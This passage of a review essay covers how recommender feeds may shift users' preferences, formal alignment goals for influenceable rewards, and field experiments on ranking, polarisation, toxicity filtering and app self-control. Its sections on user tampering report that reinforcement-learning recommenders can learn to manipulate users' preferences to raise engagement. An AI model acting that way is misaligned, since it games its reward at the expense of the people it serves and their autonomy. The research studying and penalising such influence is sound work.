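Suppose λ is 0.25 and the user's alternative is online gambling, which has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 6, giving a choice score of 4.5. A lecture with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores only 3.5, so if the platform recommends it, the user still gambles. A popular science programme with an enrichment of 5 and a temptation of 6 scores 5.75, so the user watches it instead of gambling. But the same programme harms a student whose alternative is revising for an exam, which has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3 and so also scores 4.5. The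 student would revise if the platform recommended the lecture, but watches the programme if it recommends that, and loses 4 points of enrichment.

Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows all these quantities except which alternative the user has at a given moment, its best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will choose the alternative. In practice the platform would have to estimate these quantities. To make this possible, they assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, which is also the usual reason for trusting surveys over clicks. In simulations, including one built on a dataset of 32 million film ratings, their method beat recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. That dataset doesn't record which films people were offered, so the team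 had to simulate the choices, and the test shows only that the method works if people choose as the model assumes. They say the results apply better to YouTube and Netflix than to X or Instagram, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it.

### Why a feed might change what people want

In both models, users' preferences stay the same however much they view. If viewing can change those preferences, a system can increase engagement either by finding posts that suit the user or by shifting the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may exist for them, or a strong taste for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild interest in many.

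Changing users' preferences can increase the clicks a system is built to maximise only if those clicks are counted over a long enough period. Suppose that filling someone's feed with football loses ten clicks this week, because they don't much like football, but turns them into a fan who clicks fifty more times over the season. This strategy works for a system that maximises clicks over the season, but not for one that maximises this week's clicks. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the greatest total reward over many steps, can discover such a strategy without anyone intending it. The total counts clicks equally before and after the user's preferences change, and includes no penalty for changing them.

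A later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), proves a more general version. It considers a person whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back, and scores each step by the preferences the person has at the time. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period every strategy that maximises the total score will change the person's preferences. This is because the loss from making the change is limited, and a steady gain eventually outweighs it.

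Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A system optimised only for the next click will show clickbait even though this gradually destroys the user's trust, while a system with a longer horizon can learn that clickbait reduces later clicks. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender's learned strategy of changing users' preferences to increase its own reward. They drew causal diagrams of a typical recommender to show how its actions can affect its reward through the user's preferences. They then simulated a simple media recommender and found that Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, learned user tampering. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User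 Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains that the simulated users became more polarised when they saw opposing political views, and that the algorithm learned to exploit this. Bail and colleagues had found the same polarising effect on social media in 2018.

### Forecasting the change before launch

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies should forecast how a new recommender would change its users before they release it. A company's records contain the lists of items people saw and their choices, but not their preferences, so the team trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. A formula converted this estimate into a prediction of what the user would choose from the next list, and the network learned by comparing its predictions with the real choices. The researchers had to assume the formula, in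 which a user becomes steadily more likely to choose an item the better it fits their preferences.

Once trained, the network can simulate a user of an unreleased recommender. The network estimates the user's preferences, the recommender offers a list, and the simulated user chooses from it. The network then adds that choice to the history and repeats the process.

The team also judged the changes it forecast, by measuring how far they departed from two "safe shifts", changes it trusted not to be especially troubling. This meant it did not have to define good and bad changes. In one safe shift, the user's initial preferences stay the same. In the other, preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. To measure the departure, the researchers calculated how much a person with the "safe" preferences would have valued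 the items a user chose under the new recommender.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, so they knew each user's preferences. Each user's taste was represented as a direction on a circle. All users started near 130 degrees but behaved more predictably around two other directions, so a recommender could get more engagement by steering them there. The table gives average totals per user for three recommenders.

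| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the chosen items by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, and its users ended up choosing things that they would not have valued, on balance, by either standard. The short-horizon recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Penalising departures from the safe shifts greatly improved the scores by both standards but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising is unlikely to agree.

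The team based those results on the simulated users' true preferences, which no company has. When it used the trained network's estimates instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly, but the harmful one looked much better than it was. Measured by random-feed preferences, the harmful recommender's estimated value was 2.05, while its true value was −1.09. A company could use such estimates to choose between two recommenders, but it would be unwise to treat a positive score as a sign of safety.

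Neither definition of a safe shift measures whether users would endorse the change on reflection, so the penalty is open to Ashton and Franklin's objection that people welcome some of the changes a recommender causes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they accept this for the sake of caution.

### From an incentive to a working feed

These theorems and simulations show that some recommenders have an incentive to change their users. A real feed would act on this incentive only if its goal rewards later engagement, real people's preferences can be moved in a direction that increases engagement, and the software learns how to move them. The simulations meet all three conditions by design. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that as of 2022 nobody had measured how much preference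 manipulation happened in practice. Sparr does not claim that tampering is happening, or even that existing methods could do it.

Platforms probably meet the condition about goals only in part. YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations, but the weighted sums that rank many feeds score each post by the immediate reactions it is likely to get. The crisp-bowl model fits such feeds better. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed produces longer sessions could make the feed steadily more moreish without changing users' tastes. If it ran its tests for long enough, it might also change those tastes without reinforcement learning, since a version that made users easier to please would tend to win those tests.

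Only research on real people can show whether their preferences are movable in this way.

### Which preferences should judge

If a feed changes its users' preferences, anyone evaluating the feed has to decide which preferences to judge it by. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues provides a precise way to state this problem. Researchers usually describe a decision-making system with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set of "cognitive states", each written θ and each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person evaluates things, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change the world, the person's cognitive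 state or both, so a step that scores well by the person's old preferences may score badly by their new ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that a designer might give such a system, and find a flaw in every one. One goal scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, which is roughly what a long-horizon recommender does when it adds up clicks. This can reward the system for changing the person's preferences. Scoring everything by their initial preferences can trap them in those, even if they might have wanted to change. Scoring everything by their final preferences gives the system "carte blanche" to influence them, because their earlier objections no longer count.

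The last of the eight goals is the researchers' own and rests on a rule they call "unambiguous desirability". A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, passes if

EU(policy, θ) ≥ EU(inaction, θ) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach

where EU is the total reward that the policy can be expected to bring, judged by θ throughout. No possible version of the person may think that they would have been better off if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the designer chooses one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

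To apply this rule to a feed, we have to decide what counts as inaction. It could be a chronological feed, a random one or no app at all, and the result might differ for each. The rule also covers only the cognitive states that some policy could bring about. If no available feed would ever leave users calm and well informed, the rule leaves out the judgement they would make in that state, although reflective endorsement depends on that judgement more than any other.

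Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think this rule is too cautious to be useful, since inaction always passes and often nothing else will. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want to set limits on it instead. One of their limits, which they call reflective endorsement, is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history of what the system did and how the person's situation, preferences and beliefs developed, and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end. D measures their dissatisfaction when they look back, and is high if they would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The designer will tolerate dissatisfaction up to ε. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D. Despite its name, the constraint doesn't require reflection, since θ_T is whatever the person prefers at the end, whether or not they have thought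 about it.

### One user, two feeds, three verdicts

Suppose a platform can offer two feeds, Digest and Arena. Digest is calm and informative, while Arena is full of arguments. A user can be in one of two states, preferring calm or preferring arguments, and starts out preferring calm. Digest doesn't change their preferences. Arena makes them prefer arguments after one week, and the change lasts. The table shows how a user in each state scores a week of each feed compared with a chronological feed. The chronological feed counts as inaction, scores zero and doesn't change preferences.

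| User's state | Digest | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers calm | +2 | −3 |
| Prefers arguments | −1 | +4 |

Over four weeks, a user who prefers calm would give Digest a total of +8 and Arena −12. A user who prefers arguments would give Digest −4 and Arena +16.

Digest is acceptable by the user's initial preferences and Arena isn't, but each is acceptable by the preferences the user has after four weeks of it. After Digest, the user still prefers calm, scores the month at +8 and wouldn't swap it for anything else on offer. After Arena, the user prefers arguments, scores the month at +16 and wouldn't swap it either. Both feeds satisfy Kanwal and Tran's constraint even if the designer tolerates no dissatisfaction, though Arena does so only because it produced the preferences used to judge it. A designer who simply maximised the final score would choose Arena. Neither feed is acceptable under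 the unanimity rule of Carroll and colleagues, because the user would score each below zero in one preference state, so the user is left with the chronological feed.

The unanimity verdict is odd because Digest fails on the objection of a user who prefers arguments, and that user would exist only if the platform had run Arena. The final-preference verdict is worse because it lets a feed gain approval by changing what its users prefer, as philosophers had feared. Kanwal and Tran don't rely on unanimity alone. They would also limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, forbid it to increase the factual errors behind those preferences, and discourage it from setting people's short-term wants against their values. A strict enough limit on shifts would rule out Arena.

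With the same numbers, a system that scores each week by the user's preferences at the time makes a different choice depending on its horizon. Over three weeks Digest scores 6 and Arena scores −3 + 4 + 4 = 5, so the system chooses Digest. Over four weeks Digest scores 8 and Arena scores 9, so it chooses Arena.

Now suppose that Arena is a feed of opera, Digest plays the pop songs the user already likes, and the two states are preferring pop and preferring opera. The numbers stay the same, but many people would now judge by the user's final preferences and think the user had gained something. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. The same mathematics can describe sinister or welcome influence, so the right verdict may depend on something the model leaves out.

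Ashton and Franklin's meta-preferences are one candidate. A person may want to learn to like opera and not want to become someone who enjoys online arguments. The table cannot record either wish because it scores weeks of each feed but not the change from one state to the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes directly. If the user's initial preferences gave +20 to becoming an opera lover and −20 to becoming a lover of arguments, their four-week total would be +8 for the opera feed and −32 for the argument feed.

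## Experiments on whether feeds change attitudes and tastes

The models of preference shift assume that what people see in a feed can change what they think or want. Researchers test this by randomly assigning people to different feeds, and most of the large experiments have been about politics.

### Switching ranking off in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one (Guess et al., *Science*, 2023). People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably differ from those of people who kept the ranked feed. Nor did their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. According to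 Milli and colleagues, the team measured polarisation between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Related experiments on Meta's platforms, which removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not reduce polarisation either.

The experiment only tested what happens when people who are used to a ranked feed lose it for a few months. It doesn't establish that ranking has little effect on political opinions, because opinions that ranking helped form could persist after it is removed. To find out whether ranking shaped people's opinions in the first place, researchers also need to switch it on for people who haven't had it.

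### Switching ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In 2023 X let its users choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a "For you" tab, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. This let the researchers assign people to feeds without the company's help. They recruited US users through the polling firm YouGov, asked which tab each person normally used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their tab and answering a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people completed.

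Of the people who had been using the chronological feed, the team kept about half on it and moved the rest to the algorithmic feed. They split the people who had been using the algorithmic feed in the same way. They then compared those who moved with those who stayed, separately for each starting feed, to estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. The first three columns of figures are for people who began on the chronological feed, and the last is for people who began on the algorithmic one.

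| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |

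The Republican priorities were issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. All of the effects of switching on, but none of the effects of switching off, are larger than chance would easily explain.

Only about 1,200 participants began on the chronological feed, so the estimated effects of switching the algorithm on are imprecise. For the Trump question, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Researchers who test many outcomes are also likely to find a large effect by chance, so the team guarded against this by combining all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

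Switching the algorithmic feed off moved the same index by only 0.02 SD. Three times as many people began with the algorithmic feed on as with it off, so this estimate is more precise, with a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD. If switching it off had undone the effect of switching it on, the researchers would almost certainly have detected the change.

Neither switch changed people's party loyalties, affective polarisation or life satisfaction, though the algorithm seems to have changed their opinions on current issues. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The conservative shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

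In the second survey, 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let a browser extension check, the figure was 89 per cent. The researchers grouped people by assigned feed even if they had strayed from it, so the estimates probably understate the effect slightly. About a fifth of those who completed the first survey dropped out before the second, but the share was nearly the same for both feeds.

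### Why the effects may not reverse

The browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts that each volunteer would see in each tab. The algorithm promoted posts that drew a lot of engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was only one percentage point higher in the algorithmic feed. The mix of sources differed more. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 per cent in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27.3 and 21.5 per cent respectively.

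People who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of political activists, but not liberal ones. Someone who follows an activist while using the algorithmic feed will keep seeing that activist's posts in the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological tab would have shown 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts to people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than to people who had never switched it on.

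By the time people leave the algorithmic feed, they already follow some of the accounts it recommended, which would explain why switching it off has so little effect. The experiment did not test this directly, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, although some press coverage suggested otherwise. Gauthier and colleagues infer lasting effects from the finding that people already using the algorithmic feed did not change their opinions when they left it.

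If the same thing happens on Facebook and Instagram, the 2020 result shows less than it first seemed to. The people in that experiment were used to a ranked feed, and their friends, pages and groups may already have reflected what it had shown them. A chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from the same sources. The null result would then be good evidence that a few months without ranking don't change people's politics, but it wouldn't tell us much about how they formed their views.

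However, the difference between the studies could have other explanations. Politics is a large part of the conversation on X, and its algorithm favoured one side. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not change average opinion, even when people first switched it on. Nobody has run an experiment that switches the algorithm on for Facebook or Instagram users.

The people who began on X's chronological feed were also unusual, because the algorithmic feed was the default and these 24 per cent had actively chosen not to use it. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. The researchers reweighted the two groups to make them similar in these respects and still found that only switching the algorithm on had an effect. But they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a wish to control one's own feed, and people with that trait may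 react differently to an algorithm. Because the researchers assigned feeds at random among those who began on the chronological feed, we can be fairly confident that the algorithm changed these users' opinions. We can be less confident that it had the same effect on people who accepted the default when they joined.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching people from one feed to another changes thousands of posts at once, so it can't show which posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed the position of only hostile political posts. They give the details in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For you" feed on X, and a language model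 checked every political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features, as about a tenth of the posts in an ordinary feed did.

The team ran two experiments side by side in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed them. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it took hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the reader's feed. Each experiment had its own control group, and the feed changes lasted a week.

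Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Neither result is very secure on its own, since the interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of about the same size, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

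The similar sizes of the two effects are a little puzzling. The first group saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group, while the second saw only 23 per cent more. If the effect were proportional to the change in the number of hostile posts, it should have been about four times as large in the first group. The added posts may have had more influence because they agreed with the reader's politics, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

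The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness almost 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked afterwards about the whole week, they found no reliable difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years of the average rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the rise has lasted for decades, while the researchers took their last measurement one day after the experiment.

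These results are compatible with the finding that switching between X's two feeds doesn't affect polarisation, because Piccardi and colleagues hid nearly all the hostile posts, whereas the chronological feed still includes plenty. Their experiment shows that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, but it doesn't show that X's ranking has done so overall.

About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "basically" couldn't notice the reranking. This makes the results more trustworthy, because people who don't know what has changed can't easily give the answers they think the researchers want. It also means participants had no chance to object to the change in their feelings about the other party.

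### Five other ways to rank a feed

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether such effects would last on several platforms. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five new ranking systems, which changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The experiment lasted six months, from before the 2024 US election until after the January 2025 inauguration. Three of the systems came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. Several promoted "bridging" posts, which are likely to help people on opposing sides understand each other or find common ground.

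| Ranking system | What it did | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | −0.020 | −0.064* |
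| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both sides to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

An asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time if the ranking had no effect. Negative numbers mean less polarisation in the third column and worse experiences in the fourth.

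All five estimates show a fall in polarisation, and the researchers had planned in advance to combine them. The effect is tiny: if scores followed a bell curve, the average person with one of the new feeds would be less polarised than about 51 per cent of the control group. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but this change falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither change is clear on its own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

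Stray and colleagues argue that a platform could reduce polarisation in this way without necessarily harming its business. They report that participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are small, but on their computers participants spent only about six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit.

The time figures may contain a mistake. The paper presents them as averages for all five systems, but they are almost identical to its figures for the two Uprank Bridging systems alone. A simple average of the five individual estimates would be a loss of about 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a gain of only 0.13 on X, so the increase on X may be smaller than the headline figure. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day. Whether users would spend less time on a platform therefore depends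 on both the platform and the system it adopts.

The researchers asked people whether, in the previous two weeks, they had learned something useful on each platform, connected meaningfully with someone, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The experiences people reported were slightly worse overall with the new feeds, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that news can be upsetting and that people can dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced posts that people might have valued.

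Add News reduced polarisation the most but also worsened people's experiences the most. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by almost as much without clearly worsening people's experiences. Designers may therefore be able to avoid this trade-off, but they can't assume that a feed that reduces polarisation will also be more pleasant to use.

The sample is large but not typical of social media users. The team had to contact more than 250,000 people to find enough who used these platforms on a computer and would keep the extension installed for at least a week. Only 3,739 completed the last survey. Dropout rates were similar across the groups, so dropout probably didn't create a false difference between them. The extension also couldn't change the feeds on people's phones, which may have weakened the effects.

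Experiments of this kind can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once, as Milli and colleagues point out about the 2020 study. Ranking gives people a reason to write the kind of post it rewards, and changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers barely alters that incentive. If angry posts stopped attracting an audience, politicians and journalists might write fewer of them, and everyone's feed would become calmer. Experiments that change only what participants see could therefore underestimate the effect of ranking on attitudes.

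### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) report in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a University of Warwick working paper, that people felt worse when toxic content was hidden from their feeds. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if software predicted that at least a third of human readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a conversation. This cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.8 per cent to almost nothing. The researchers analysed results for 664 people, some recruited during the 2024 election campaign and some in 2025.

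After six weeks, people with the filtered feeds had more symptoms of anxiety and depression than the control group, by 0.15 standard deviations. Filtering raised the share whose answers suggested at least moderate anxiety or depression by 12 percentage points. At the start, that share was about 31 per cent. The difference remained after twelve weeks, but it was less certain because fewer people answered that survey.

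Hiding any content might disrupt a feed, so the researchers gave some of the control group an extension that hid about as many posts at random. Those people did no worse than people whose extension hid nothing, which suggests that losing toxic posts in particular caused the harm.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the reason is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 SD among the people they asked about it in both surveys. Toxic posts often come from friends, or from people on the reader's own political side, and they show what others are arguing about. Someone may not enjoy her cousin's furious posts about a local election, but without them she knows less about his life. In line with this explanation, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic.

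This result comes from one fairly small experiment, and the analysis includes fewer than half of the people who enrolled. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by contrast, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had almost no effect on well-being. That system was tested on more people, and its estimate is precise enough to make a change of 0.15 SD unlikely. Differences in design could matter, since the smaller experiment hid toxic posts and asked about clinical symptoms, while the Challenge system only moved toxic posts down and its participants were asked how often they felt cheerful, calm or rested. The smaller experiment's finding is a good reason to measure loneliness and mental health before filtering everyone's feed, but it doesn't yet show that filtering is generally harmful.

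The experiment also shows why asking people what they want may not be enough. The researchers found no sign that people with filtered feeds went looking for the missing toxic posts, and these people were no more likely than the control group to say that their experience of social media had changed. If asked beforehand, many might have chosen a feed without insults. Under the standard of reflective endorsement, that choice counts fully only if people know how the feed would affect them, and hardly anyone could have known.

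The researchers don't conclude that platforms should stop moderating, since toxic posts can harm the people they target and encourage violence offline. They suggest putting a warning on such posts and letting users decide whether to read them, or letting users set their own threshold for what the platform hides.

### Tastes outside politics

Experiments on music, films and other entertainment give only limited evidence that recommendations change what people like. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, entertainment accounts supplied 52 per cent of the posts in X's algorithmic feed and 42 per cent in the chronological one, but people who switched to the algorithm did not go on to follow a larger share of such accounts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) recommended podcasts to about 900,000 Spotify users, based either on each person's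 taste in music or on what was popular with similar people. The personalised suggestions increased podcast listening by about 29 per cent and made each person's choice of podcasts less varied. Listening also changed in parts of the app where the experiment had not altered the recommendations. People may have developed new interests, or they may just have been returning to programmes they had already found. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people false predictions of how much they would like something and found that their own ratings moved towards the prediction. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had found the same with films that people had rated before. But seeing a prediction can influence the rating someone gives without changing how much they enjoyed the film. A better test would be to take the recommendations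 away and see what people choose some months later.

### What the participants would have said

The four newer political and toxicity experiments measured opinions, feelings, symptoms and use of the platforms, but none reports whether participants approved of the new feed or of its effect on them. The closest questions were about experience. Piccardi and colleagues asked whether the extension had affected people's time on X, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked whether participants' experience of social media had changed, and Stray and colleagues asked about good and bad experiences on each platform. A person could answer all these questions without considering whether they wanted the feed or were glad that it had changed their mind.

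The omission matters most for the X users who began on the chronological feed. They had rejected the algorithmic feed before the experiment, and after seven weeks with it some of them held different opinions. Those changes would count equally towards the 5.5-point shift whether the users said the new accounts had taught them things their old sources left out or were dismayed to learn that the feed had shown fewer news reports and more activists.

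We also can't assume that people would welcome a feed because it is better for society. Many of the benefits of lower polarisation go to other people, while the user has to read the feed every day. Suppose a woman who believes that the other party is a danger to democracy learns that a company has made her feel warmer towards the party's supporters by hiding their critics' angriest posts. She may feel that the company has dulled a justified anger, and she might also object to feeling cooler towards her own side. Someone else might be relieved to be less angry and wish the company had done it sooner. We can't tell from the average change in warmth how many people would react in each way.

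A user might also understand exactly how a quarrelsome feed works, enjoy it, and approve of it after careful thought, while the people they insult are harmed. The user's reflective endorsement is a test of whether that user is treated with respect, so the feed's effects on everyone else need a separate argument.

People may find it easier to endorse a change they help to make. Stray and colleagues compare Add News with an earlier experiment by Levy (2021), who asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 SD in Levy's experiment and 0.044 SD with Add News. Levy's participants could see which outlets they were adding and why those posts appeared in their feeds. Agreeing to subscribe doesn't prove that they endorsed becoming less polarised, but they had more opportunity to consider it than people whose feeds changed without their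 noticing.

Researchers could add an endorsement test to most of these experiments with little extra effort. At the end, they could tell participants which feed they had used, what it promoted and how it had changed people's answers on average, and then ask whether they would keep it. They couldn't tell any one person how much the feed had changed them, because an experiment estimates the average difference between groups and nobody knows what that person would have thought with the other feed. Participants could still say whether they would accept the risk of such a change, and researchers could ask again a few weeks later to see whether their answers were settled.

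## Experiments on time use, habit and self-control

In economics, a commitment device is a restriction that people place on their own future choices, such as asking a housemate to hide the biscuits. People who adopt one freely, and especially those who pay for it, evidently don't endorse everything they would otherwise do. Researchers can therefore use commitment devices to test endorsement through behaviour instead of relying on what people say. This partly answers the complaint that people can tell a researcher they would prefer documentaries without having to act on it.

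Setting a time limit is only a partial test of whether users would endorse a feed on reflection. Someone who limits Instagram to half an hour a day has decided against using it for longer, at a time when nothing on the screen was tempting them. But they may know little about how the feed works, and they haven't necessarily approved of the first half hour.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them limit themselves

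In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a test of this kind with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was on their screen, but not what they were viewing in it. The researchers tracked use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. After a three-week baseline period, the researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently of each other, so a participant could receive both, one or neither.

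One treatment paid participants a bonus to use the six apps less. They earned $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over 20 days, up to $150, or $2.50 per hour of reduced use. The researchers announced the bonus three weeks before it began. During the bonus period, people in the bonus group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than people without the bonus, a reduction of 39 per cent. They still used them for 19 fewer minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that.

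The other treatment was a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Participants weren't paid to use it, and changes to a limit took effect the next day. People who reached a limit could ask for more time, but most had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend their limits at all. About 89 per cent of the group set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such a limit more than three weeks after the last survey. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent.

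The researchers also asked people with the limit feature to choose between keeping it for three weeks and receiving various sums of money, and carried out the choices of a few participants picked at random. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature. About 58 per cent would give up some money for it, and 20 per cent would give up more than $10.

### Telling habit from self-control

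In the researchers' model, habit means that using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The bonus group's lower use after the payments ended is evidence of habit, because they no longer had a financial reason to hold back. But habits can be welcome, such as practising the piano.

People have a self-control problem with an app when they use it more than they would have chosen beforehand. Setting limits on their own use is evidence of this problem, especially if they pay for the limits, because people with a strong habit and no inner conflict would have no reason to restrict themselves.

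The researchers also asked participants to predict their use over the coming weeks, reminded them of their recent use and offered a small reward for accuracy. People with neither treatment still underestimated their use in every survey, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. The crisp-bowl model assumes that users know how their sessions usually turn out, and this evidence suggests they nearly do. Participants also understood that habits persist, because they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended. A person who planned ahead would therefore have started cutting down before the bonus began, to make the paid weeks easier. The bonus group did cut down early, but only by about 12 per cent as much as the researchers' model predicts for such a person.

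### How 22 minutes becomes 48

Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use of these apps. They reach it in two steps.

The researchers first estimated the strength of temptation in dollars. Paying people $2.50 for each hour of use they gave up reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If demand is linear, a reduction of a full hour would take 2.50 × 60/56, or about $2.68. Limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks, the same reduction that a charge of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour, would have produced. If limits remove all temptation, as the researchers assume, temptation makes people behave as though someone were paying them $1.09 an hour to use the apps.

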